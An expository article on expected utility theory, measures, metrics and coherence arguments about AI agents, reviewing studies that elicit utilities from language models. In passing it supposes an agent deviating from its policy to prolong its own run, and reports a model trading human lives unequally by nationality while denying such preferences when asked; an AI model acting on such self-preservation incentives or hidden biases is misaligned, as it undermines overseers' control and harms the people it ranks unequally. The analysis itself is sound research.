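# Utility functions over world states: measures, metrics and expectations in reasoning about AI agents

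## Outcomes, utilities, measures and metrics

In economics and much of philosophy, expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will bring about. The agent assigns a number to each possible outcome, weights that number by the outcome's probability under a given action, adds the results, and picks the action with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the theory in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Ten years later, Leonard Savage extended it to agents that must supply their own probabilities.

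Writers on AI safety use the theory to describe machines. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives two reasons. First, competition may favour agents that behave as if they maximised some objective, whether or not anyone designed them to. Second, reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training AI agents, scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward. The introduction also acknowledges a serious drawback of the classical picture, which assumes unlimited computation because the agent must average over exponentially many possible courses of events.

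Arguments about AI often refer to the share of possible futures that would be good, or to world states close to the present one. The first kind of claim requires a measure, which gives the size of a set of outcomes, and the second requires a metric, which gives the distance between two outcomes. Expected utility theory supplies neither, so these arguments have to add them.

### A decision with three outcomes

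The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The walker may end up dry and unencumbered, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet. These three outcomes make up the *outcome space*, the set of things to which the agent's utility function assigns values. An *event* is a set of outcomes, or a proposition, that can have a probability. For example, "the walker stays dry" is an event containing two of the three outcomes.

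A *measure* assigns sizes to sets of outcomes, so that the size of a union of disjoint sets is the sum of their sizes. A *probability measure* is a measure that gives the whole space size 1. If "free and dry" has probability 0.4 and "encumbered and dry" has probability 0, then "dry" has probability 0.4. An outcome with probability zero is still in the space. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) treats a probability of zero as the agent's confident belief that the outcome will not arise, even though neither logic nor the laws of nature exclude it.

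A *utility function* assigns a real number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. With a 60 per cent chance of rain, the walker's problem looks like this.

| Action | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | encumbered, dry: 5 | encumbered, dry: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | free, dry: 10 | 4 |

Decision theorists use "state" to mean a feature of the world outside the agent's control, such as rain or no rain. This is looser than a world state, which is a complete description of the world at one moment.

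The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is written EU(a) = Σ P_a(o) · U(o), where P_a(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent performs action a, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it gives 5 whatever the weather, so the walker should take it.

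This calculation doesn't use distances between outcomes. A *metric* is a rule that gives every pair of outcomes a distance, which is zero between an outcome and itself, positive between any two different outcomes, the same in both directions, and never longer than a detour through a third outcome. For example, we can describe each outcome of the walk by two yes-or-no features, wet and burdened, and define the distance between two outcomes as the number of features on which they differ. "Free and dry" is then 1 away from "encumbered and dry" and 1 away from "wet", while "wet" and "encumbered and dry" are 2 apart. If wetness counts five times as much, the distances become 1, 5 and 6. The expected utilities are 5 and 4 in both cases. A companion entry on rivals to expected utility, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, lists three components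 of the theory, none of which is a metric: utilities, probabilities, and the rule that an act is worth its expected utility.

Relabelling the outcomes also leaves the expected utility unchanged. They could be called A, B and C, or 17, 3 and 400. As long as each outcome keeps its probability and utility, the sum has the same terms, perhaps in another order. The distance between the labels 3 and 400 does not affect the sum.

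*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also models an AI agent using a set of outcomes and a utility function on that set. The agent moves through a decision tree, following a strategy that yields a probability distribution over outcomes. The expected utility of this distribution is at least as high as that of any other distribution available in the tree. The formalism leaves open what the outcomes consist of. *Math for AI safety* assigns utilities to whole trajectories, and expected utility is calculated the same way.

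### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The number 5 for carrying an umbrella has to come from somewhere. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived such numbers from preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states their theorem for a finite set of outcomes and a set of lotteries that includes every mixture of its members, so that a lottery may have other lotteries as prizes. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy four conditions:

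- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so after the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

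An agent satisfies all four exactly when it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on the outcomes. Its preferences determine this function only up to scale and zero point. If U represents the preferences, so does aU + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

The encyclopedia's example has three holiday destinations, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, in ascending order of preference. We offer the agent a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff, and adjust the chances until the agent is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The same preferences can therefore be described by giving Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1, or of 1, 4 and 5.

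The walker's utilities behave in the same way. Doubling each of them and adding 3 changes the two actions' scores from 5 and 4 to 13 and 11, which leaves their ranking the same. But a change that preserves only the order of the outcomes can reverse the ranking of the actions. If "wet" is 2, "encumbered and dry" is 4 and "free and dry" is 8, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4.

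The two walkers choose differently because they need different chances of staying dry to give up the umbrella. The walker with utilities 0, 5 and 10 is indifferent between carrying it and a lottery with an even chance of walking free and dry or getting soaked. The walker with utilities 2, 4 and 8 is indifferent when the chance of walking free and dry is one in three. Leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 0.4 chance of walking free and dry, so the first walker carries the umbrella and the second leaves it.

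The difference in utility between two outcomes measures how much the agent cares about the difference between them, which may have little to do with how much the outcomes differ. The agent's preferences fix the ratio of one utility difference to another, and the encyclopedia uses the word "distance", in quotation marks, for differences in desirability. But utility differences need not be a metric on outcomes, because two outcomes can have the same utility however much they differ, and a metric allows zero distance only between an outcome and itself.

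Maurice Allais, a critic of these conditions, devised a well-known case against Independence in the early 1950s. In one version, people choose between two options before one of a hundred tickets is drawn. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket; the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. But if the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is removed from both options, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prizes. Independence rules out this switch because both options changed in the same way, and no utility function over the sums of money represents both choices.

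The theorem proves that a suitable function exists, but people sometimes draw stronger conclusions from it. It does not show that the function is stored in the agent's head or circuits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility points out that an agent who can be represented as maximising expected utility can equally be represented as failing to maximise it, with beliefs that break the laws of probability.

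Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their lotteries as given. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, again without using distances. An agent who would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize thinks rain more likely. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies Savage's framework to an AI customer-service agent that can refund customers. The uncertain states are the cost of the item, whether it works, and whether the customer is telling the truth. If preferences over acts satisfy Savage's postulates, they yield a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome. One of these postulates is that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs.

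### Infinitely many outcomes

Rainfall varies continuously, which a finite table of outcomes doesn't show. Let the outcome be the number of millimetres that fall on a walker without an umbrella, anywhere from 0 to 10, and let the utility be 10 minus that number. Suppose the walker assigns each interval in this range a probability proportional to its length, so that "between 2 and 5 millimetres" has probability 0.3. Any exact amount, such as 3.7 millimetres, then has probability zero. Multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability always gives zero, so adding these products can't give the expected utility of the walk. The sum has to be replaced by an integral, which uses the probabilities of sets of outcomes.

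A measure needs a family of events to be defined on. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) gives the usual definition of such a family, called a *σ-algebra*, as a collection of subsets closed under complements, countable unions and countable intersections. Closure under complements means that if "more than 5 millimetres" is an event, so is "5 millimetres or less". With three outcomes, every subset can be an event. On a continuum, this is impossible for ordinary length, because mathematicians can construct sets so irregular that no rule can assign them a length and still behave as length should.

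A measure must then assign each event a size, and the utility function must be *measurable*, which means that for every number c, the outcomes with utility above c form an event. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) states this condition when it defines expected utility as an integral over a probability space. Without this condition, the probability that utility exceeds 7, for example, might be undefined, in which case expected utility would be undefined too.

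The integral itself is less forbidding than its name, the Lebesgue integral. Cut the scale of utility from 0 to 10 into ten equal bands. In the rainfall example each band has probability 0.1. If every outcome counts at the bottom of its band, the average is 4.5; if every outcome counts at the top, it is 5.5. A hundred bands give 4.95 and 5.05. The two figures close in on 5, and that is the expected utility. The bands divide the scale of utilities and leave the outcomes where they are, which is why the method works on sets of outcomes that have no distances at all. (Infinite spaces also call for extra conditions on preferences, and with unbounded utilities the average may fail to exist.)

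*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds its model of AI alignment from these parts. Its outcome space is the set X of states of the world, and a value function assigns each state a number in some interval. The paper requires value functions to be measurable and makes X a standard Borel space, so its events are as well behaved as those on the real line. This Borel structure specifies which sets of states are events, but does not single out distances between states.

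### Nearness without numbers

A *topology* has more structure than a bare set but less than a metric. It specifies which outcomes count as arbitrarily near which, without assigning numerical distances. Formally, it is a family of "open" sets that includes the empty set, the whole space, every union of its members and every intersection of finitely many of them. In the usual topology on amounts of rain, the amounts 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on get arbitrarily near zero.

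Different metrics can define the same topology. For example, the distance between two amounts of rain could be the difference between them or the difference between their square roots. The step from 1 millimetre to 4 is three times as long as the step from 0 to 1 under the first metric, and equally long under the second. The same sequences converge to the same limits under both metrics, so the topology alone doesn't determine which step is longer.

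A utility function is *continuous* if it has no jumps, meaning that outcomes close enough to a given outcome have utilities as close as one likes to its utility. The function "10 minus the rainfall" is continuous. If the walker instead has a coat that keeps out all rain below 2 millimetres and fails completely from 2 millimetres upwards, the utility is 10 below that threshold and 0 from there on. This function jumps at 2, but it is still measurable and its expected value is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so a utility function need not be continuous to have an expected value. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (2023) observes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern result requires no topology on the outcomes, and derives the further condition that preferences must meet for the utility function to be continuous. An argument that a slight change in the world changes its value only slightly therefore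 needs an assumption beyond the agent maximising expected utility.

### Likely, large and near

The likelihood of a set of outcomes, the size of that set, and the distance between two outcomes are easy to confuse. The agent's probability measure gives the likelihood of a set. Its size depends on a *base measure*, which is used to calculate the set's share of the outcome space and can be a count of outcomes, a length, or a default probability distribution. A metric gives the distance between two outcomes.

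The rainfall example shows how the confusion arises. The stretch from 2 to 5 millimetres has probability 0.3 and makes up 0.3 of the length of the range, and its endpoints are 3 millimetres apart, which is also 0.3 of the range. The three values agree only because the outcomes lie along a line and the walker spread probability evenly over it.

In another example, an office has twenty light switches, each on or off, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations. The base measure counts configurations, and the distance between two configurations is the number of switches on which they differ. The agent knows that the caretaker nearly always turns all the lights off at night, and sometimes leaves them all on for the cleaners.

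| Set of configurations | Agent's probability | Share by count | Distance from "all off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All off | 0.9 | about 1 in a million | 0 |
| All on | 0.09 | about 1 in a million | 20 |
| Exactly one on | 0.001 | about 20 in a million | 1 |
| Exactly ten on | 0.001 | 17.6 per cent | 10 |

The agent assigns 99 per cent of the probability to "all off" and "all on" together, although they are equally small and as far apart as two configurations can be. It assigns equal probability to "exactly one on" and "exactly ten on", although the first set has 20 members and the second has 184,756. Configurations with a single switch on are the closest to "all off", but the agent hardly expects to see one. The other two columns therefore do not determine the agent's probabilities. The distances in this table do determine the shares, but only because each row includes every configuration at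 its distance. The set containing only the configuration with just the first switch on is also at distance 1 from "all off", but it is a twentieth of the size of "exactly one on".

An agent choosing whether to send someone to check the lights needs both the probabilities and the utilities, and the table does not contain utilities. If one of the switches powers an incubator, two configurations at distance 1 may have very different utilities.

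*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* distinguishes two measures on the same outcome space. Its "optimizer" takes a degree of optimising power, a target value function and an initial prior over world states, and returns a new probability distribution over those states. The prior can serve as a base measure, giving the size of each set of states before optimisation. The new distribution gives the probability of each set afterwards, and a set that was tiny under the prior may end up with nearly all the probability.

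## What counts as an outcome: states, histories or descriptions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any set of outcomes. An outcome could be a world state, a *history* (a whole course of events over time), or whatever a short sentence describes, such as "you receive a kayak". The choice of outcomes determines which behaviour counts as irrational, and therefore how much we learn from knowing that an agent maximises expected utility.

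Much of the debate about this concerns a single argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, which Richard Ngo quotes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Yudkowsky argues that agents with incoherent preferences behave in self-defeating ways. The usual example is the *money pump*, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it where it started, but with less money. He adds that strong enough optimisation should remove any such failure that is easy to find, so people should not expect to catch a highly capable AI violating the conditions of decision theory.

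### A round trip for $150

In Ngo's version, an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Call the cities A, B and C. Suppose that an outcome consists of a city and a bank balance, that being in a city has a fixed value, and that every dollar adds 1 to utility. If the agent treats each purchase as a choice between moving and staying, its purchases imply that:

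- u(B) > u(A) + 50
- u(C) > u(B) + 50
- u(A) > u(C) + 50

Together these give u(A) > u(A) + 150, which no number satisfies. The agent is incoherent.

If the outcomes are histories, the agent's options on the first morning include staying in A and keeping its money, going to B and stopping there, and travelling the whole circuit. A utility function that assigns 1 to the whole circuit and 0 to every other history ranks these options consistently, and the agent's behaviour maximizes it. On this reading the agent likes going round in a circle, as passengers on a sightseeing bus do.

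The contradiction also depends on the assumption that more money is better. The agent passes through four different outcomes: A with $150, B with $100, C with $50, and A with nothing. Without that assumption, a utility function that rises along this list fits all three purchases. Wanting to be poor would be strange, but the theorem allows it. Ngo adds that the agent comes home slightly older and with new memories, so it never returns to the state it left. If outcomes are complete world states, the agent never faces the same choice twice, and its actual choices cannot form a cycle.

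| What counts as an outcome | Does the round trip show incoherence? |
|---|---|
| City and balance, with every dollar adding the same utility | Yes |
| City and balance, with any utility function allowed | No, the agent may prefer to be poorer |
| Complete world state | No, the agent never returns to the same state |
| History | No, the agent may prefer histories that contain the trip |

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

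Ngo credits the point about histories to Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, whose earlier argument covers all behaviour. Let π be the agent's *policy*, a rule that gives its action after any course of events. Define the utility of a complete history as 1 if the agent's action matched π at every step, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π gets utility 1 however the environment responds. No agent can get more, so π maximises expected utility under any probabilities.

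Shah's own construction awards one point for each step at which the action matches π. This agrees with scoring the history as a whole if the number of steps is fixed. If the agent can prolong its own run, however, it might deviate from π once to survive and collect more points later. Scoring the whole history removes that incentive.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. It perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which it twitches whenever it can act, and 0 to the rest. Yet the robot has no plans and would not try to stop someone from unplugging it. A robot that moves at random maximises an even simpler function, which gives every history the same utility and so makes every behaviour optimal.

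*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's argument. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not imply that a system is goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but objects that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. The research organisation AI Impacts agrees with Shah on the logical point, stating in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that an agent with any record of behaviour could have a utility function that rates that record above every alternative.

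A utility function built in this way has no predictive value. Suppose someone watches the robot twitch for an hour. One utility function rewards twitching forever, and another rewards an hour of twitching followed by the construction of a power station. Both fit the robot's behavior during that hour perfectly. To choose between them, the observer would already need to know the robot's policy, and then the utility function wouldn't help predict what the robot does next.

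Shah thinks that people may well build goal-directed agents, and that such agents could be dangerous. But he claims that this forecast rests on facts about people, training and technology, and that nobody can derive it from the theorem alone.

### Should an AI care about states?

Some readers reply that Yudkowsky was thinking of states, not histories. They argue that the money pump is an example of irrationality only if utility attaches to states, and they expect AI agents to have such utilities. Ngo makes this reply precise by giving each state a fixed value and defining the utility of being in a state as that value plus the expected utility of the best course of action from there. An agent is coherent if it always chooses the action with the highest expected utility under this definition.

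If the states are just the cities, this condition rules out endless circling. Suppose each day in city X adds a fixed amount, u(X), to the total, and each fare subtracts 50. Three days of circling yield u(A) + u(B) + u(C) − 150. Three days in the agent's favourite city yield at least u(A) + u(B) + u(C), because three times the largest of three numbers is never less than their sum. Once the agent is in its favourite city, it should therefore stay there.

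No coherence theorem requires utilities to attach to states, as Ngo points out, and many ordinary goals are not about single states. He imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The world may contain no trace of whether anyone read it in a particular year, so no single state determines whether she succeeded. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play a whole song. He would not achieve this by playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. Ngo adds that nearly everyone cares to some extent about duties and virtues, and that people who do are also better described as caring about histories.

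Shah's answer to the reply is that states alone would not rescue the argument unless they were very coarse, recording only the features that people care about. A state that records the traveller's sunburn already blocks the charge of incoherence. One that records only the city does not, but someone has to decide that the city matters and the sunburn doesn't, and the theorem gives no help with that decision. Ngo draws the same conclusion and proposes to give up formal coherence as a predictor of real-world behaviour. (He later added a note that he had lost confidence in his exact definitions but stood by the broad thrust of the post.)

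A better reply is that training would tend to remove the habit of going round in circles. Developers who use reinforcement learning usually score an agent on results, and an agent that used up its resources on round trips would score badly. This is a good reason to expect many AI agents to care about results, but it depends on how they are scored, because an agent rewarded for making round trips would learn to make them.

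Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. She defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and holds that the coherence arguments imply a pressure towards it. Shah's construction cannot refute this claim, because it proves only that every behaviour is compatible with maximising something. Some behaviours may still be more likely than others to survive as an agent is trained or revises itself.

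The claim that an agent maximises expected utility can be tested only if someone specifies what counts as an outcome before observing the agent. If only the agent's city and its money count, and more money is better, then a round trip for $150 refutes the claim, because the agent ends up in the same city with less money. No trip could refute the claim if they were allowed to decide afterwards what counted.

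### Five hundred sentences

Ngo's traveller can never face the same choice twice, but a language model nearly can. Clearing the conversation returns the model to its starting condition, so an experimenter can ask it thousands of questions about the same outcomes without earlier answers affecting later ones.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models have preferences that a utility function can describe. The outcomes are a fixed list of 500 short descriptions. Some are trivial, such as receiving a kayak or $10. Others include becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each question presents two descriptions as observations about the world, asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and allows only the answers "A" and "B".

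Despite that wording, the descriptions are not world states. "You receive a kayak" is true in countless states, so it is an event, and the model has to fill in the rest of the world for itself. The descriptions also don't exclude one another, as outcomes in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem do, since someone could receive a kayak in the same year that poverty falls. (Some versions of decision theory assign utilities directly to events.)

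A list of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs. If a model's preferences follow a utility function, 500 numbers, one per outcome, are enough to reproduce its choices in all of these pairs, apart from noise. Researchers can test this by estimating the numbers from some of the pairs and using them to predict the model's choices in the others.

Mazeika and colleagues put most questions ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders. To allow for inconsistent answers they used a *Thurstonian model*, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one question to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

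P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two outcomes have the same average, each wins half the time. If x is ahead by 1 and both variances are 0.5, x wins about 84 per cent of the time, and a lead of 2 raises this to about 98 per cent. The researchers started with a random selection of pairs, then concentrated on outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

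These utilities are inferred from how consistently the model chooses one option over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived theirs from choices between lotteries. The two methods can give different utilities. For example, a language model might choose $20 over $10 every time but refuse to take even the slightest risk for the extra $10.

### Coherence and scale

The main text of *Utility Engineering* lists 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, but its appendix lists 28 open-source and 5 proprietary. They range from Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. Mazeika and colleagues ordered the models by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

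Models with higher scores had firmer preferences, and a utility function predicted their answers on unseen pairs more accurately. These models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Random answers would form cycles in 25 per cent of triples, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The researchers also trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a number from a model's internal activations, to predict the average and variance of each outcome's utility. The probes worked better in larger models, which suggests that the ranking has some counterpart inside the network.

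To test whether models' choices fit expected utility, which requires more than a consistent ranking, the researchers added lotteries to the list, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices, then compared it with the expected utility calculated from the utilities of its prizes. The average gap between the two was smaller in more capable models.

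The same held when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Across models, the correlation between MMLU score and the size of the error was −0.68. Larger models thus come closer to satisfying the expected utility formula, but this does not show that they satisfy it.

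Another test bears directly on Ngo's condition for states. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. One starting state might lead to the good final state 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. If a model values the starting states only for what they lead to, the utilities it assigns them should follow from these probabilities and the utilities of the final states. The fit improved with model scale, but it was poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, for instance by making hard work reduce the chance of promotion. The models' preferences therefore seem to reflect how events usually unfold, not just the probabilities given in the question.

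Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum they would save from a fire. The estimated utilities often failed to predict the answers. Even the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility only a little over 60 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did so 36.6 per cent of the time.

These percentages are all averages over a particular list of outcomes, so the measured coherence depends on how the researchers sampled the outcome space, and decision theory has no rule for choosing the sample. Choosing between an asteroid impact and a kayak is easy, and almost any model would look coherent on a list full of such pairs. A list of 500 nearly equivalent outcomes would be a much harder test.

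### Order, wording and forced choice

When models had no firm preference, the order of the options often determined the answer. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. In either order, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" in uncertain cases.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as indifference when the model is forced to choose, so they average over the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split. This made the estimated utilities considerably better at predicting unseen choices across a wide range of models.

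The better fit shows that averaging is a sensible way to treat the data, but it doesn't show that the models are indifferent. A slight preference for the car, overridden by a stronger habit of answering "A", would produce the same answers. A small change in the sum should also end real indifference. If GPT-4o valued the car at exactly $3,000, it should choose $3,500 over the car in both orders. If it answered "A" in both orders at $2,500, $3,000 and $4,000, while preferring more money to less, no single price for the car would fit its answers. Three sums of money are too few to tell these possibilities apart.

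Changing the wording had less effect. The researchers tried seven languages, typing errors, altered punctuation, rephrased questions, different option labels, and long passages of code before the question. The utilities correlated strongly across these variations in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the only models in these checks. Changing the randomness setting also had little effect, with correlations above 0.99.

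The model's utilities depended heavily on who it was told to be. When a model played American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. A good impersonation should produce this pattern, but it means that the utilities belong to a model in a given role, and one network can play many roles.

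A model's utilities may also depend on whether it reasons before answering. The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* concerns the relative value of human lives. The researchers estimated utilities for different numbers of lives, fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b for each country, and calculated how many lives in one country the model would trade for one in another. GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a forum post, presents updated rates from a similar method. In the discussion of that post, a commenter quotes Mazeika as writing that the rates come much closer to 1 when the model reasons before it answers. If so, an experimenter must specify the conditions under which the model chooses as well as the list of outcomes, because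 the list alone does not determine the utilities.

### Replications, and what models do

The pairwise results also hold in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven such models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, using four lists of outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and list, the estimated utilities predicted between 88.9 and 100 per cent of the unseen choices, with a mean of 94.4 per cent. Choices about religions were the easiest to predict, with a mean of 98.6 per cent, and choices about policies the hardest, with a mean of 92.1 per cent. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the same question format to GPT-5.1 and scenarios about education, with five trials in each order for every pair.

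It is much less clear whether these rankings guide behaviour. *Do LLMs have desires* points out that people show they value something by working for it. A model choosing between two letters has no chance to do this. The post proposes telling the model that an outcome will happen if it performs well on a task, then checking whether it tries harder for the outcomes it ranked higher. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its estimated rankings in behavioural experiments, and its full title calls the result a "utility-behavior gap".

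Economists distinguish *stated* preferences, which people report, from *revealed* preferences, which their choices show. *Utility Engineering* relies mainly on stated preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead examines models' choices between real-world tasks, and criticises an earlier comparison by Gu, Wang and Han because the choices it used to reveal preferences were still hypothetical. It also summarises two other studies from 2026. Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences. Huang and colleagues found that different models state nearly identical values but often act inconsistently with them.

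A ranking can also predict pairwise choices well without being the kind of utility function that expected utility requires. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models that estimate how much a person would pay for things. If a model's estimates are $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that $10 would make that person indifferent to exchanging one for the other. The researchers measured how far the models' answers were from the closest consistent set and concluded that no single utility function summarises them faithfully.

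These judgements were about a person's preferences, so they are not direct evidence about the models' own. They do show a kind of failure that most pairwise tests would miss. A model could rank the lamp above the clock every time and still give conflicting answers about the size of the difference. An expected utility maximiser needs those sizes to choose between lotteries.

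## What preferences must satisfy before expected utility can be defined

If there are finitely many outcomes, we can turn any complete and transitive ranking into a utility function by giving the worst outcome 1, the next worst 2, and so on. With infinitely many outcomes, such a ranking may have no utility function. Even if one exists, the agent may not rank lotteries by their expected utility. Mathematicians rule out these problems with further assumptions, each of which excludes preferences that an agent could have.

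### Rankings that no numbers can represent

Suppose a delivery robot's outcomes are pairs (s, v), where s is safety and v is speed, both between 0 and 1. The robot ranks them *lexicographically*, as a dictionary orders words. It always prefers the safer outcome, however slow, and compares speeds only when safety is equal. This ranking of the unit square is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it.

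To prove this, suppose that u is such a function. For every safety level s, the robot prefers (s, 1) to (s, 0), so u(s, 1) is greater than u(s, 0), and we can choose a rational number r(s) between them. If t is a higher safety level than s, the robot prefers (t, 0) to (s, 1), so

r(s) < u(s, 1) < u(t, 0) < r(t).

Different safety levels therefore have different rational numbers. But the rational numbers are countable, meaning that we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the real numbers between 0 and 1 are not. There aren't enough rationals for every safety level to have its own, so u cannot exist. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* gives the same example for the square without its edges.

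Gérard Debreu found the exact condition for a utility function to exist, and *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) proves a version of it. If equally good outcomes are treated as one, a complete and transitive ranking has a utility function exactly when some countable set Z of outcomes is *order-dense*: whenever the agent prefers x to y and neither is in Z, some member of Z ranks strictly between them. For example, the rational numbers are order-dense in the real numbers. Given such a set, we can assign numbers to its members one at a time, keeping them in order of preference, and then fit the remaining outcomes into the gaps.

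The robot's ranking fails this condition because any outcome ranked between two outcomes with the same safety level must also have that level. Z would therefore need at least one member for every safety level s, which is too many for a countable set.

The trouble also arises in one dimension, as when Fishburn ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by absolute value, with ties going to the positive number. Nothing ranks between −0.3 and 0.3, or between any other number and its negative, so Z would have to contain a member of every such pair. Fishburn concedes that the condition lacks "a simple, intuitive interpretation".

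If the robot rounds safety to three decimal places, its ranking again has a utility function, 2000s + v, because the smallest step in safety adds 2 and speed can never add more than 1. But this solves the problem only when outcomes are certain. Suppose the robot prefers a late delivery to any lottery between a prompt delivery and an injury, however small the chance of injury. Then no lottery between a prompt delivery and an injury is exactly as good as a late delivery, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's Continuity condition, so the robot's preferences have no expected utility representation, even with only three outcomes.

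### From a few prizes to an integral

If an agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, we can give each lottery P a value U(P) that respects mixing:

U(pP + (1 − p)Q) = pU(P) + (1 − p)U(Q).

A lottery with finitely many prizes is a mixture of sure outcomes, so applying this equation repeatedly gives its expected utility. A spinner that can stop anywhere on a dial from 0 to 1, with equal probability for equal lengths, is not a mixture of finitely many sure outcomes, so the equation alone does not relate its utility to the utilities of the points on the dial.

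Consider an agent that values a lottery on [0, 1] by the probability in its *continuous part*, which is whatever probability remains after we remove every single outcome that has a positive probability of its own:

V(P) = 1 − Σ P({x}),

where the sum runs over all such outcomes x. A sure outcome has value 0, and so does any lottery with finitely many prizes. The spinner has value 1. If a coin toss decides between the spinner and a fixed prize, the value is 1/2.

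This rule satisfies all four conditions. Ranking lotteries by a number makes the preferences complete and transitive. When we mix two lotteries, the probabilities of single outcomes mix in the same proportion, so V of the mixture is the weighted average of V for the two lotteries, and Independence and Continuity follow. Yet V is not an expected utility. The agent is indifferent between all sure outcomes, so any utility function for it would have to be constant and so give every lottery the same expected value. But the agent prefers the spinner to any point at which it could stop.

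Fishburn excludes such rules with a *dominance* axiom. If a lottery R is better than every outcome in some set, then no lottery that is certain to yield an outcome from that set is better than R. Likewise, if R is worse than every outcome in the set, no such lottery is worse than R. In the example, let R be the coin toss between the spinner and a fixed prize. R has value 1/2 and is better than every point on the dial, so the axiom forbids the agent to prefer the spinner to R. The rule in the example violates the axiom because it gives the spinner a value of 1.

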